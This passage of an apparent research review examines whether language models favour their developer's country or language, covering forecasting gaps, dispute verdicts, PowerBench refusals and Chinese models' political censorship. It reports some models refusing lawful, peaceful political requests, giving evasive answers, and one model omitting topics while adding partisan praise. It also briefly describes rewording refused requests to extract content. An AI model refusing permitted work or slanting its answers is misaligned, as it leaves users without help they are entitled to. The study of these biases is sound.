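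*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports that models that accept images as well as text agreed with the Chinese state's position in 16.0 percent of answers to questions in Chinese and 5.9 percent of answers to questions in English. After the researchers controlled for where the developers were based, asking in Chinese still multiplied the odds of such an answer by 3.67, and the increase was nearly the same in every model family. A tester who questioned Chinese models in Chinese and American models in English could therefore mistake an effect of language for an effect of the models' country of origin. Asking every model the same questions in both languages avoids this.

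That separates the effect of the language from the effect of the developer, but it doesn't show that the training text caused the language effect. Post-training may differ between languages, or a model may adapt its answer to the likely reader.

A model that knows the local facts may still treat another country as the standard. *Location Not Found* (2026) asked models questions whose answers depend on where the user lives, in languages spoken in more than one place. In an average of 17.5 percent of responses, models gave the right local answer but added unrequested American norms. If Chinese models do this too, the more likely reason is that so much of the web is about the United States, though the same behaviour in an American model might look ethnocentric.

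### Why was ChatGPT more optimistic than DeepSeek about Chinese companies?

The study that Boing Boing described is the most thorough one of an information gap, and it found the opposite of home favouritism. Cao, Wang and Yi (2026), in *When LLMs Go Abroad*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 the names and stock codes of 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Each model forecast every company's share price and earnings per share for 31 December 2024, about six months after its training data ended, and wrote a short description of the company. The researchers scored the tone of each description with a dictionary of positive and negative financial words.

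GPT-4.1's price forecasts averaged 2.42 yuan higher than DeepSeek's, a gap equal to 12.5 percent of the average actual price of 19.28 yuan. The published averages imply that DeepSeek's forecasts averaged about 19.55 yuan, which is close to the actual price, and GPT-4.1's about 21.97 yuan, which is about 14 percent too high. Both models overestimated earnings per share, with DeepSeek averaging about 0.77 yuan and GPT-4.1 about 1.17 yuan against an actual 0.59.

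Neither model forecast individual companies well. Zhang (2026), in *When LLMs Go Abroad*, a commentary with the same title as the paper, calculates that DeepSeek's price forecasts were off by an average of 8.8 yuan and that GPT-4.1's errors were 12.3 percent larger. The earnings forecasts were even less accurate. By the same calculation, DeepSeek's were off by an average of about 2.7 yuan per share, more than four times the average earnings. All the main forecasts were also for a single day, so a rise or fall in the whole market could have changed which model looked more accurate, but not which was more optimistic.

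Cao and colleagues believe that GPT-4.1 had missed bad news that appeared only in the Chinese press. They repeated the comparison under several conditions to test this against other explanations:

| Condition | Price gap | Earnings gap | Tone gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 2.42 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Prompt in Mandarin | 1.52 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Both models can search the web | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
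| Chinese news added to the prompt | −0.80 (n.s.) | 0.02 (n.s.) | 0.01 (n.s.) |
| Invented Chinese companies | −0.23 (n.s.) | 0.08 (n.s.) | 0.00 (n.s.) |
| American companies | −0.15 (n.s.) | −0.10 (n.s.) | 0.03 (n.s.) |

Positive numbers mean that the American model was more optimistic, and "n.s." marks gaps that the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

**News gaps.** Chinese outlets published an average of 27 articles about each company in the two years before the models' training data ended, and American outlets 1.7. For each company, Cao and colleagues calculated

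negative news gap = (Chinese negative articles − American negative articles) / (Chinese negative articles + American negative articles)

A company with 14 negative articles in China and 1 in America has a negative news gap of 13/15, or 0.87. The positive news gap is calculated the same way. If missing news explains GPT-4.1's optimism, the model should be more optimistic where it missed bad news and less optimistic where it missed good news. The price forecasts fit this well. When all of a company's negative coverage appeared in China, GPT-4.1's forecast was about 3 yuan higher than DeepSeek's. When all of its positive coverage appeared in China, GPT-4.1's forecast was about 0.7 yuan lower.

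The evidence is weaker for the other two measures. Cao and colleagues say that the earnings gap also reverses when the missing news is good, but their coefficients imply that it only shrinks, from 0.47 to 0.30 yuan. For companies whose coverage was equally negative in both countries, the price gap nearly disappeared, but the earnings gap was still 0.33 and the tone gap had barely changed. Zhang adds that a news gap could mean that the two countries' media cover different companies, report different facts about the same company, or interpret the same facts differently.

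Some Chinese companies are cross-listed on American exchanges, so they have more disclosure and press coverage in English. For these companies, the price gap was about 30 percent smaller and the earnings gap 55 percent smaller, while the tone gap hardly changed. The first two results are what one would expect if GPT-4.1 knew more about these companies.

Cao and colleagues then added news to the prompt, giving GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek the abstracts of all Chinese articles about each company from June 2022 to June 2024. This eliminated the gaps between the models' price and earnings forecasts, almost entirely because GPT-4.1's forecasts changed. The result for tone is less certain because two analyses in the paper disagree. In one, the remaining gap is 0.01, but the other implies that GPT-4.1 became much more negative than DeepSeek.

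Cao and colleagues infer that the news was missing from GPT-4.1's training text. They argue that if the model had learned the news only weakly, adding the articles would have closed just part of the gap. This isn't a safe inference, because a model can use the text in its prompt without drawing on weakly learned information. Cao and colleagues also take DeepSeek's stability as a sign that it had already learned the news. But its average price forecast changed by only 0.002 yuan after it received two years of news, so it may have made little use of the articles.

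The articles were also negative more often than positive, and bad news might lower an optimistic model's forecasts regardless of why it was optimistic. Testing both models with equally negative articles already in their training data would help separate these possibilities. If GPT-4.1's forecasts fell just as much, missing information would not be the explanation.

**Invented companies.** OpenAI might have trained GPT-4.1 to be upbeat about anything Chinese. To test this, Cao and colleagues made up 100 companies with Chinese-sounding names, which neither model could know about, and found no significant gap. The sample is small, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the price gap runs from about −0.8 to +0.4 yuan, well below the original 2.42. Zhang asks how a model can make a meaningful forecast for a company that doesn't exist, and where the analysis got the financial data it controls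 for. These are fair questions, but a model that reacted to Chinese names should have reacted here too. The test can't rule out a preference that appears only when a model recognises a company.

The two models did not differ significantly on 5,844 American companies, so GPT-4.1 is not more optimistic in general. Cao and colleagues suggest that both models had plenty of English-language information about these companies.

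They conclude that missing information is a main cause of the gap, but accept that post-training or the way each model responds to prompts could explain some of it. This conclusion is reasonable for the price forecasts, and the web-search result supports it for all three measures. They also stress that nobody could have predicted the direction of the bias, because it depends on what the training text happens to leave out.

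The study compares one American model with one Chinese model, so it can't establish that American models in general are more optimistic about Chinese companies. Zhang suggests that DeepSeek may have been better calibrated because it had more contact with Chinese users. Zhang also points out that economists usually study home bias by watching how one investor treats domestic and foreign assets, whereas Cao and colleagues compared how two models treat the same assets.

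An information gap can also hide a home preference. Suppose missing news raised GPT-4.1's price forecasts by 3.4 yuan, and DeepSeek raised its own by 1 yuan because it favoured Chinese companies. GPT-4.1's forecasts would still be 2.4 yuan higher, as in the original test. Once both models had the news, DeepSeek's forecasts were in fact 0.8 yuan higher than GPT-4.1's. The confidence interval runs from about 2.5 yuan higher to 0.9 yuan lower, so this is not evidence that DeepSeek favours Chinese companies, but it doesn't rule out a sizeable preference either.

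### How can a tester control for training data?

Counting mentions is the most direct method, but it requires access to the training text, which the developers of most leading models keep secret. Open text collections are an imperfect substitute, because a developer may filter them or repeat some parts more than others. Names are also ambiguous, so Mozafari and colleagues had to discard "us" as a name for the United States.

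A raw count of country names can also hide what the text is about. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) counted country names in the captions of a huge image collection. China came first, with 1.78 million, but only 23 percent of those images included a person. Some of the others may well have shown porcelain, which is also called "china". The United States came third overall but first for images with people.

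A tester with reliable counts can limit comparisons to countries that appear about equally often, but the text about those countries may still differ in tone. In BERT's training text, Chinese and Indian people appeared in similar numbers of sentences (359,000 and 417,000), but the sentences about Indians were more positive. Matching on frequency also fails for the United States, the country that matters most in tests of American models, because "American" appeared in more than two and a half times as many sentences as "German", the next most common.

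Regression does not need matched pairs. It estimates how ratings change with frequency, tone, wealth and other influences, so the tester can check whether the home country is still rated higher than these would predict. But it removes only the influences that the tester has thought to measure. Van Loon and colleagues included a reasonable set of controls but missed the one that mattered. If the influences rise and fall together, as wealth and internet use do, regression also can't reliably separate their effects. With 30 countries and half a dozen controls, the result may depend on which controls the tester includes.

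Invented names remove the effect of frequency, since no training text mentions them. They may not remove the effect of tone, because a model can associate a new name with similar names it knows. *Obscured but Not Erased* (2025) replaced nationalities in a set of questions with names typical of each country. Models made fewer stereotyped errors, but still made some. Cao and colleagues used such associations when they gave their invented companies Chinese-sounding names, but the associations are a problem for a tester who wants a neutral baseline.

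Supplying the same information to every model works well when the question is about facts that some models lack, but the result depends heavily on which information is chosen. Cao and colleagues used the Chinese press, which was more negative than positive about companies. For a question about the Chinese government, articles from the same press could lead every model to the same overly favourable answer, because the state controls much of what the press publishes about politics. Including sources from several countries would reduce this risk, though the tester would still have to decide how much of each to include.

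If a preference appears only after post-training, as Bladon and Bent found for Qwen, the pretraining text cannot be the whole explanation, because the base model learned from the same text. But post-training may introduce frequency effects of its own. Developers often use a reward model, a separate program that learns from people's judgements to score answers, and then train the assistant to produce high-scoring answers.

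*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) asked for the greatest thing ever in one word and had ten reward models each score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. The models scored common tokens higher than they deserved. An assistant trained with one of these models could come to prefer a frequently mentioned country even if none of the people who judged its answers preferred it. Researchers could mistake that preference for favouritism. They could also make the opposite mistake and overlook a bias that the base model already had, if a multiple-choice question fails to detect it.

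### Can a tester correct for too much?

In a hypothetical case, a Chinese developer trains its model on far more flattering articles about China than its foreign competitors use. Its model rates China 0.8 points higher than theirs do on a ten-point scale, and an outside standard shows that the competitors' ratings are accurate. A tester measures the tone of each developer's training text and finds that differences in tone account for 0.6 of the 0.8 points. It is then unclear whether the home effect is the full 0.8 points or only the 0.2 that tone doesn't explain.

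The home effect is 0.8, because the model rates China that much higher than the facts warrant. The flattering articles caused this favouritism, but they don't make China any better. The remaining 0.2 is a narrower measure of how much the model would still favour China if every developer had used text with the same tone. Reporting 0.2 as the home effect would excuse the developer for the consequences of its choice of data.

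Users are exposed to the full 0.8-point effect whatever its source, but it is still useful to know how much of it comes from the text. If nearly all of it does, the developer should change the text or supply better information. If little of it does, the developer should look at post-training.

A tester can often avoid over-correction by considering which differences in the data are specific to particular developers. If every developer's text mentions the United States ten times as often as Indonesia, all of their models should be affected in roughly the same way. That effect becomes part of the shared rating and mostly cancels when the tester compares models, so it needs no further correction. Differences between one developer's text and another's don't cancel, so controlling for each model's own training text is the correction most likely to remove a genuine home effect.

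Developers choose only some of the differences in the text. OpenAI doesn't decide what Chinese newspapers print, but it does decide how much Chinese text to collect and which publishers to pay. Cao and colleagues are therefore only partly right to describe the news gaps as exogenous (arising outside the models) and contrast them with developers' decisions. Paywalls and licences limit those decisions, and the cheapest text to collect may be the text that everyone else uses.

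A developer's data may favour its country by design, by neglect or because better text was unavailable, and a tester cannot tell which from the ratings alone. The tester should report the home effect before and after correcting for training data, and say which differences in the text the correction removed. Calling the corrected figure the model's "true" preference would be misleading, because the model has no views of countries apart from those it learned from text.

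## Do models favour their developer's country?

Chinese models often treat China more favourably than American and French models do, but most Chinese models don't prefer China to other countries. There is little evidence that American models favour the United States because their developers are based there. The results are mixed partly because researchers have measured different things, such as models' refusals and their verdicts on invented disputes.

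The best evidence for a home effect comes from Bladon and Bent, who tested Qwen 2.5 and six other model families, each in base and post-trained versions. Four of the seven developers are Chinese, two are American (Meta and Google) and one, Mistral, is French. The test used eight countries, which form 28 pairs. In each type of dispute, the first-named country was the aggressor in some versions and the defender in others.

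Bladon and Bent ran the 14 models in three languages, asking about each account both who acted more justifiably and who acted less justifiably. They kept the 31 of 79 accounts for which the two questions got opposite answers in at least 70 percent of the 42 model-language combinations. A looser rule that kept 75 accounts did not reverse any effect, and a stricter rule that kept 18 raised Qwen's score only from 2.91 to 3.05.

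The table shows the results for English prompts, in log-odds. A positive score means the model favoured China over the other seven countries on average.

| Model | Developer country | Change from base model | Score after post-training | Score when it explains first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | China | +3.06 | +2.91 | +0.84 |
| GLM 4 | China | +1.36 | −0.10 | −2.47 |
| Baichuan 2 | China | +0.42 | +0.17 | −0.37 |
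| Yi 1.5 | China | −0.25 | −0.72 | −0.38 |
| Llama 3 | United States | about −0.75 | −0.96 | −0.52 |
| Gemma 4 | United States | about −0.75 | −1.01 | −4.65 |
| Mistral 7B | France | −2.04 | −2.77 | −3.27 |

Six of the seven models moved in the direction Bladon and Bent associate with their developer, towards China for Chinese companies and away from it for Western ones. The exception is Yi, which also seemed to have moved towards China until the researchers accounted for its tendency to open answers with a bracket.

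Six out of seven is weak evidence by itself, since seven coin flips would give a split at least that uneven 12.5 percent of the time. A test that also uses the size of each change gives a p-value of 0.032, but this rises to about 0.07 without GLM. GLM's base version already leaned clearly against China (−1.47). Bladon and Bent suspect that this version had already been trained on instructions, in which case GLM's change does not measure the effect of post-training alone.

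A simpler comparison gives more support to the hypothesis that models favour their developer's country. All three Western models moved further against China than any of the four Chinese models did. If the developer's country made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 35. The scores after post-training separate the two groups in the same way. This evidence is somewhat weaker if the comparison was chosen after seeing the results, but it still suggests that the developer's country matters.

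### What does a move against China show?

It does not show that a Western model favours its own country. Mistral counts as one of the six successes because it moved against China, yet its score for France in English was −1.46, so it preferred other countries to its own. (It became mildly favourable to France when asked in French.)

The American models do not seem to favour the United States either. Llama, Gemma and Mistral preferred China's rivals most strongly when the rival was Indonesia, Canada or Australia, and least strongly when it was the United States. If Llama and Gemma favoured America, they should have preferred it most strongly. Instead, the models seem to disfavour China, and perhaps powerful countries in general.

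Among the Chinese models, only Qwen clearly favoured China overall. Baichuan was too close to neutral to show a clear preference, and it favoured China only against Venezuela and Indonesia. Yi chose China over the United States (+1.43) but Canada over China (−1.80).

Slightly more than half of Qwen's preference remained when the researchers told it to answer as neutrally as possible regardless of the countries involved, so the preference is unlikely to be a quirk of the prompt. They also replaced the real countries with invented ones. Qwen's favourite was Zhaodong (+0.88), which sounds Chinese, and its least favourite was Bretherland (−1.03), which sounds English. Mistral ranked Bretherland first. The invented countries have no record of conduct, so the models must have been reacting to the names.

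But a user might not notice the preference. When the models explained their reasoning before answering, Qwen's final choices favoured China no more often than China's rivals, because Qwen tended to choose whichever country was listed second. The probabilities behind those choices still favoured China by about 2.3 to 1. GLM, another Chinese model, leaned strongly against China after explaining its reasoning.

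The evidence that post-training created these preferences is weaker than the evidence that the preferences exist. Qwen's base version put 99.8 percent of its probability on the two permitted letters, but it may not have connected each letter with a country. In that case, even a strong preference would look like neutrality, and post-training may only have taught the model to express it. One way to check would be to train the base model on multiple-choice questions that mention no countries, then repeat the test. If the preference for China then appeared, it would have come from pretraining.

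Even if post-training created Qwen's preference, Alibaba may not have intended it. Bladon and Bent point out that training for another purpose, such as helpfulness, could shift a model's preferences between countries as a side effect.

All seven models are also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a developer adjusts in training), and most date from 2023 or 2024. Larger and newer models may behave differently.

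### Helping one country take power from another

*PowerBench* tested 24 mostly newer models, 12 from the United States and 12 from China, and found no detectable home effect. In each test, a user asks for help to gain power, reduce someone else's power, or take power from another party, for example by winning a licence that a competitor now holds. The system prompt gives the user's country, and the request gives the nationality of the person or group affected. The researchers swapped the two nationalities and compared how often each model refused.

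They pooled requests that set the United States against China with requests that set an American ally against a Chinese ally. For each model, the comparison is

odds ratio = odds of refusal when the American side would lose / odds of refusal when the Chinese side would lose

Both American and Chinese models were more willing to help with requests to reduce another party's power when the American side would lose. The tendency was slightly stronger in the American models, whose ratio was 0.78, compared with 0.87 for the Chinese ones. If models protected their developer's country, the ratio would be above 1 for American models and below 1 for Chinese ones.

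The Chinese models' odds ratio is about 1.11 times that of the American models, whereas a home effect would make this ratio less than 1. The published p-value of 0.43 implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.86 to 1.44. At the lower end, the Chinese models' odds ratio would be 14 percent below that of the American models. A reduction of that size would lower a refusal rate of 23 percent, about the average for these requests, to between 20 and 21 percent. The interval for requests to take power from someone else is similar, at about 0.84 to 1.42.

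The *PowerBench* results are therefore consistent with a small average home effect on refusals but not with a large one. They also don't show that every model is even-handed. Individual models leaned towards one side more than chance would explain, and an average over 12 Chinese models could hide one that strongly favoured China.

The researchers also separated the effect of the user's country from that of the target's. Models refused Chinese users more often than American users, and they refused requests aimed at Chinese targets more often than requests aimed at American ones. Both patterns appeared even in control requests that shifted no power, so general caution about anything involving China may explain some of the difference. Of the five groups of countries tested, the models protected the United States least from losing power. However, they were more likely to help American users gain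 power when nobody else would lose any.

These patterns could reflect a judgement about which countries are already powerful or how countries are governed. The countries aligned with China in the test were poorer, less democratic and more often under sanctions than those aligned with the United States. Whatever the reason, models from both China and the United States showed these patterns, so the patterns are part of the shared rating.

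### Ratings of leaders

Chang and colleagues asked their four models about six leaders as well as countries. In March 2025, DeepSeek, GPT-4o, Mistral and Grok (from the American company xAI) rated each leader's handling of the economy, international relations, human rights and the environment. All four rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy positively, and Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump negatively. DeepSeek was mostly positive about Xi Jinping, while the other three rated him negatively.

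DeepSeek rated Xi much higher than the other models did, which is a relative bias in his favour. But it consistently rated Macron higher than Xi, and it rated Xi slightly below neutral on human rights. So DeepSeek showed no absolute bias towards Xi, just as it showed none towards China in the country ratings.

Models from the two Western countries, France and the United States, show even less preference for their own country. Mistral did not rate Macron higher than the other models did, and the American models gave Trump, the sitting president, a negative rating. However, a leader is a poor substitute for a country, since the same American models would have looked patriotic if the test had used Biden.

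DeepSeek also rated Putin and Russia higher than the Western models did, so its relative bias is not specific to China. It may have learned from text that was more favourable to both governments, or it may just give fewer very low scores. Adding unpopular leaders from countries with no connection to China would help distinguish between these explanations. More answers from the same models would not help, because the averages are already precise. Chang and colleagues collected between 1,200 and 10,000 answers from each model, but only one of the models was Chinese.

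### Whose version of history?

Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, gave models a neutral description of a historical event and two countries' accounts of it. The model could choose either account, call both equally correct, or call both incorrect or misleading. The 109 events included the First Opium War and the Korean War, and the accounts came from the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and China. These are the results for events involving the United States and China:

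| Model | Developer country | American account | Chinese account | Both equally correct | Both incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | United States | 81% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 29% | 24% | 43% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | China | 31% | 21% | 38% | 10% |
| GigaChat-Max | Russia | 71% | 14% | 14% | 0% |

GPT-4o mini's answers fit a preference for its developer's country, but Llama's hardly do, and Qwen, a Chinese model, chose the American account somewhat more often than the Chinese one. GigaChat, a Russian model, is the clearest counterexample. It chose the American account over the Soviet one by 64 percent to 28 percent, and it also preferred the British and Chinese accounts to the Soviet one. However, the Soviet Union is not the same country as Russia, and a Russian developer might not want to defend it.

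The samples are small. Only 14 events involved the United States and China, and the researchers asked about each three times, so Qwen's lean towards the American account is based on 13 answers against 9. There is also no outside standard for which account is better. Language models drafted some of the accounts before the researchers revised them, and one country's account may be clearer or closer to the neutral description, which came mostly from Wikipedia.

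In the main test, the prompt did not label the accounts by country. With labels, GigaChat chose the American account 14 percent of the time, down from 71 percent, and called the two accounts equally correct 62 percent of the time. Its earlier preference was apparently for the account's content rather than for America. GPT-4o mini still chose the American account 71 percent of the time with labels.

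Salnikov and colleagues then swapped the labels, so that each country's name appeared on the other's account. This made Qwen reject both accounts in 67 percent of cases, up from 10 percent, and Llama in 76 percent, up from 5 percent. The researchers suggest that the swap confused the models, but rejecting both may have been sensible, because the accounts often mention countries in their text. One describes the United States as defending Greek democracy, which makes little sense as the Soviet view. An identity swap has to exchange the names throughout the text, as Abboud and colleagues did with their accounts of possible war crimes.

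Simply prompting the models to answer as a Chinese patriot had a larger effect than any difference between developers. With that prompt, all four models chose the Chinese account over the American one in at least 92 percent of cases.

### How far can the results be reconciled?

The studies conflict less than they seem to. Bladon and Bent found that Chinese models were less unfavourable to China than Western ones, and Chang and colleagues found the same of DeepSeek. But most of the Chinese models in these studies did not prefer China to other countries, and on this point the studies agree with Salnikov and colleagues.

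The small Qwen 2.5 model is an exception. It strongly preferred China to the United States, whereas the 72-billion-parameter version slightly favoured American accounts of history. The two models share a developer and generation, so neither factor can explain the difference. Their sizes might explain it, but the different ways the researchers measured preference are at least as likely to. Bladon and Bent measured the probabilities of the options in a forced choice, whereas Salnikov and colleagues counted written answers and allowed the model to say that both sides were right. Even the small Qwen's written choices did not favour China once it had explained its reasoning.

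The topics also differ. A model's training data contains a lot of text about the Korean War, much of it in English, and the model may repeat claims from that text. The training data contains nothing about an invented aircraft incident, so the model's general attitude to the two countries has more influence on its answer.

It is harder to say why *PowerBench* found no home effect, because its models, topics and measure all differ from Bladon and Bent's. Refusal is a crude measure of favour, since a model could help both countries' users equally and still side with China in a dispute. To test whether the newer generation of models explains the result, researchers could put Bladon and Bent's questions to the *PowerBench* models whose probabilities they can read, such as Gemma 4 31B. If the gap between Chinese and American models reappeared, the newer generation could not be the reason that *PowerBench*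 found no effect.

Other tests also show similar biases in models from different countries. Choi and colleagues found that American, French and Chinese models all ranked the United States as more cooperative than its Security Council voting record implied. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) reports that ten Chinese and ten American models all answered surveys about values more like Americans than like Chinese people. In the stock-forecasting study, it was the American model that was too optimistic about Chinese companies. Where models do favour their developer's country, their ratings usually differ only modestly from those that most models give.

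### Favouritism or required silence?

Chinese and Western models differ greatly on Chinese politics, but much of the difference consists of refusals. Chinese rules require companies to restrict AI output that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. AI services must also register with the authorities before they launch, and 611 had done so by November 2025, according to the think tank CEIAS. A model built under these rules may avoid certain topics without favouring China.

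In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 political questions. CEIAS reports that the Chinese models refused 30 to 60 percent of the questions and the Western models at most 3 percent. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. These gaps narrowed on less sensitive questions, so a general difference in quality or caution cannot fully explain them.

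Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, ran a more precise test by writing requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, then changing only the names of the cities and the word for the government. For example, the Chinese model Kimi gave detailed help with organising a petition in a Canadian city, but steered the user towards official channels when the city was Chinese.

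| Setting | Refusals by four Chinese models | Refusals by four American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| An invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

American models were also more likely to refuse when the setting was China, but the gap was (86.1 − 24.0) − (22.9 − 0.0) = 39.2 percentage points larger for Chinese models. This is a very large difference by developer country, and it appears in models as recent as Qwen3.8 Max. It doesn't contradict *PowerBench*, whose requests don't concern Chinese politics.

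These refusals would be favouritism towards the Chinese government if the models blocked its critics and helped its supporters. Liu and colleagues tested this by varying whether the user supported or opposed the government, and whether the user wanted to express an opinion or to organise other people. Averaged over all three settings, the Chinese models refused as follows:

| | Supports the government | Opposes the government |
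|---|---|---|
| Expressing an opinion | 23.6% | 41.7% |
| Organising other people | 53.7% | 65.7% |

The models refused requests to help organise support for a government more often than requests to help criticise one. Earlier researchers found a similar pattern in Chinese censorship of social media, which targeted collective action more than criticism.

The averages include foreign and invented governments, but the models also refused supporters of the Chinese government. The four kinds of request were equally common, and the overall refusal rate for China was 86.1 percent. Even if the models refused every request of the other three kinds, they must have refused at least 44 percent of requests from people who only wanted to express support for the Chinese government, which simple loyalty to that government would not explain.

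Asking a model to oppose a government raised the refusal rate by 15 percentage points on average, so readers may see more support than criticism and form too favourable a picture of the government. Testers should therefore report refusals of supportive and critical requests separately. They should also count evasive answers, which avoid the request without openly refusing it. These made up 2 percent of the Chinese models' political answers in English but 23 percent in Chinese.

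Silence can also look like an information gap, since the model leaves something out in both cases. Rewording a refused request helps to tell them apart, because a model that lacks the information cannot supply it under any wording. In a separate set of political requests, Liu and colleagues searched automatically for new wordings and obtained the content in 74.5 percent of the cases that Chinese models had refused in English.

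DeepSeek's failures to answer come partly from the company's service and partly from the model itself. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek's programming interface sometimes returned an error message about risky content instead of an answer. But *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that DeepSeek R1's censorship passes to other models trained on its answers, so a filter on the company's service cannot be the whole cause.

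General caution is another possible explanation. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests for it by comparing how often 19 models help with ordinary political claims and with claims critical of China that are common in mainstream Western reporting. For ten of the models, the rate for claims critical of China was less than 10 percentage points below the rate for ordinary claims, which suggests no special treatment of China. Claude Opus 5 helped more often with the claims critical of China (83 percent of the time) than with the ordinary ones (70 percent). To find out whether that is a bias against China, a tester would need matching claims critical of the United States.

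Required silence does not explain Qwen 2.5's verdicts, because Bladon and Bent left out sensitive subjects such as Taiwan and Xinjiang, and Qwen almost always gave one of the two permitted answers. Nor does it fully explain one of DeepSeek's answers to Chang and colleagues. DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that it should avoid commenting on Xi's domestic policies. Its final answer left them out, but also showed favour by declaring, "We resolutely support President Xi Jinping's leadership".

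The refusals may favour the Chinese state by protecting it from organised opposition. But these models treat people in their developers' own country worse than foreigners, because they give someone in Shanghai less help with a lawful petition than someone in Atlanta.

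## Do models favour their developer's language or culture?

A model could treat every country alike and still favour its developer's language or culture. To look for this, researchers have changed the language of a question, changed the language of a source that the model has to weigh, and compared models' values with those of people in different countries. Not everything they find could be in-group favouritism:

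| What the tester looks at | Example | Could it be in-group favouritism? |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the question | A model names a Russian inventor more often when the question is in Russian | Not by itself, because the user chose the language |
| Language of a source | Two reports conflict, and a Chinese model repeats the one in Chinese | Yes, if the reports are equally credible and Chinese models do this more than others |
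| Culture whose norms the model assumes | A model gives the American drinking age to someone who asked in Korean | Only if the model also rates or treats that culture better than the facts warrant |

A model that favours the user's language may just be serving the user well. *MLAIRE* (2026) cites studies of search engines in which people preferred results in the language of their query. A home effect would be an extra preference for the developer's language, whatever language the user writes in.

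### Which source does a model follow?

Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, hid two contradictory sentences in up to 25,000 words of news articles. For example, one sentence named John Delcroft as the original singer of Cinderfax, an invented band that no model could already know about, and the other named John Ashwren. In one version, Delcroft's article was in English and Ashwren's was in Chinese, and in the other, the researchers swapped the languages. A model that answers Ashwren the first time and Delcroft the second has followed the Chinese source both times.

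Researchers tested nine Western and three Chinese models in English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. The models almost never mentioned the contradiction. With the longest collections, GPT-5.2 gave a single name in 2,385 of 2,400 answers.

The table shows which language the models preferred when the swap changed the answer, in log-odds. A positive number favours the first language.

| Comparison | Chinese models | Western models |
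|---|---|---|
| English over Russian | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Chinese over Russian | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| Chinese over English | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| German over English | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| Turkish over English | 1.4 | −0.1 |

The bias against Russian is by far the clearest result. English beat Russian by about 25 to 1 in the Chinese models and 15 to 1 in the Western ones. The models could find the answer when every article was in Russian, so they weren't just failing to read it. An unfamiliar alphabet doesn't explain the bias either, because Chinese did well. Östling and Kurfalı leave the cause open. Chinese and Western models share the bias, so it doesn't come from models favouring their developer's language, though it would be interesting to test a Russian model such as GigaChat too.

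The evidence for a home effect is weaker. The odds of preferring Chinese to English were about three times as high for Chinese models as for Western ones (a difference of 1.1 in log-odds). Östling and Kurfalı call this "some evidence" that models favour the main language of the place they come from. But the Chinese models also preferred German and Turkish to English, so much of the gap comes from their low preference for English. The Western models were close to neutral between English and every language except Russian. The study also included only three Chinese models, all small, and two of them often failed to give either name (GLM 32 percent of the time and Yi 55 percent).

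Östling and Kurfalı say that factors other than language decide at least 90 percent of cases. This looks like a mistake, because they compare their counts for each pair of languages with 1,200, the total number of comparisons for all ten pairs. Each pair has only 120. With GPT-5 mini, language decided 97 of the 120 comparisons between English and Russian, and English won 93 of those. This was the most extreme case in the longest collections, but it shows that a source's language can matter a great deal.

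Several models also preferred whichever source was in the language of the question. GPT-5 nano rarely chose the Russian source unless the question was in Russian. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Where's Waldo?* They gave eight models, including American and Chinese ones, two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in another language. They then asked each question in both languages. The questions were about facts too recent for the models to have learned in training.

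When only one article contained the answer, the proprietary models mostly found it whichever language the question was in. Three smaller open models found it 12 to 18 percentage points more often when the question was in that article's language. When the researchers altered the English article to contradict the other one, the models strongly tended to follow the article in the question's language. Further training reduced this tendency by up to 61.5 percent. The tendency is another reason to test Chinese and American models in the same languages.

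### Do models score their home language higher?

A more direct test is to show a model the same answer in two languages and ask which is better. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) did this with 419 answers in English and Chinese, showing each pair in both orders. The correct verdict was a tie, which DeepSeek V4 Flash gave 97.5 percent of the time, GPT-4.1 mini 95.6 percent, Gemini 2.5 Flash 92.6 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 82.3 percent.

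When the models picked a winner, all four chose Chinese more often than English. Claude chose Chinese in 15.0 percent of comparisons and English in 2.6 percent, a lean of 12.4 points. DeepSeek, the only Chinese model, had the smallest lean, at 1.1 points. GPT-4.1 mini had translated the answers and may have improved some of them, but all four models judged the same translations, so this wouldn't hide any extra preference for Chinese in DeepSeek.

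All four models were better at identifying the better of two different answers when everything was in English, which is a difference in skill rather than favour. DeepSeek's accuracy, for instance, fell from 90.5 percent in English to 87.8 percent in Chinese.

Other studies of models as judges find strong language preferences, but these don't obviously match the developer's language. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports that models rated identical content 0.4 to 0.5 points higher on a five-point scale in languages such as Hindi and Hebrew than in French, Italian or Spanish. The reward models that developers use in post-training gave English the lowest scores of all. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), however, some judges almost always preferred English answers to questions in other languages, while others almost always preferred answers in the question's language, so one judge's preferences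 don't reliably predict another's.

### Who invented the radio?

The language of the question can also change which facts a model mentions. *Same question, different history* put its questions about disputed inventions in twelve languages and recorded which claimants each answer named:

| Claimant | Invention | Named when asked in the claimant's language | Named when asked in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
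| Alexander Popov | Radio | 85% (Russian) | 48% |
| Bi Sheng | Printing | 98% (Chinese) | 79% |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont | Airplane | 81% (Portuguese) | 66% |
| The Wright brothers | Airplane | 99% (English) | 98% |

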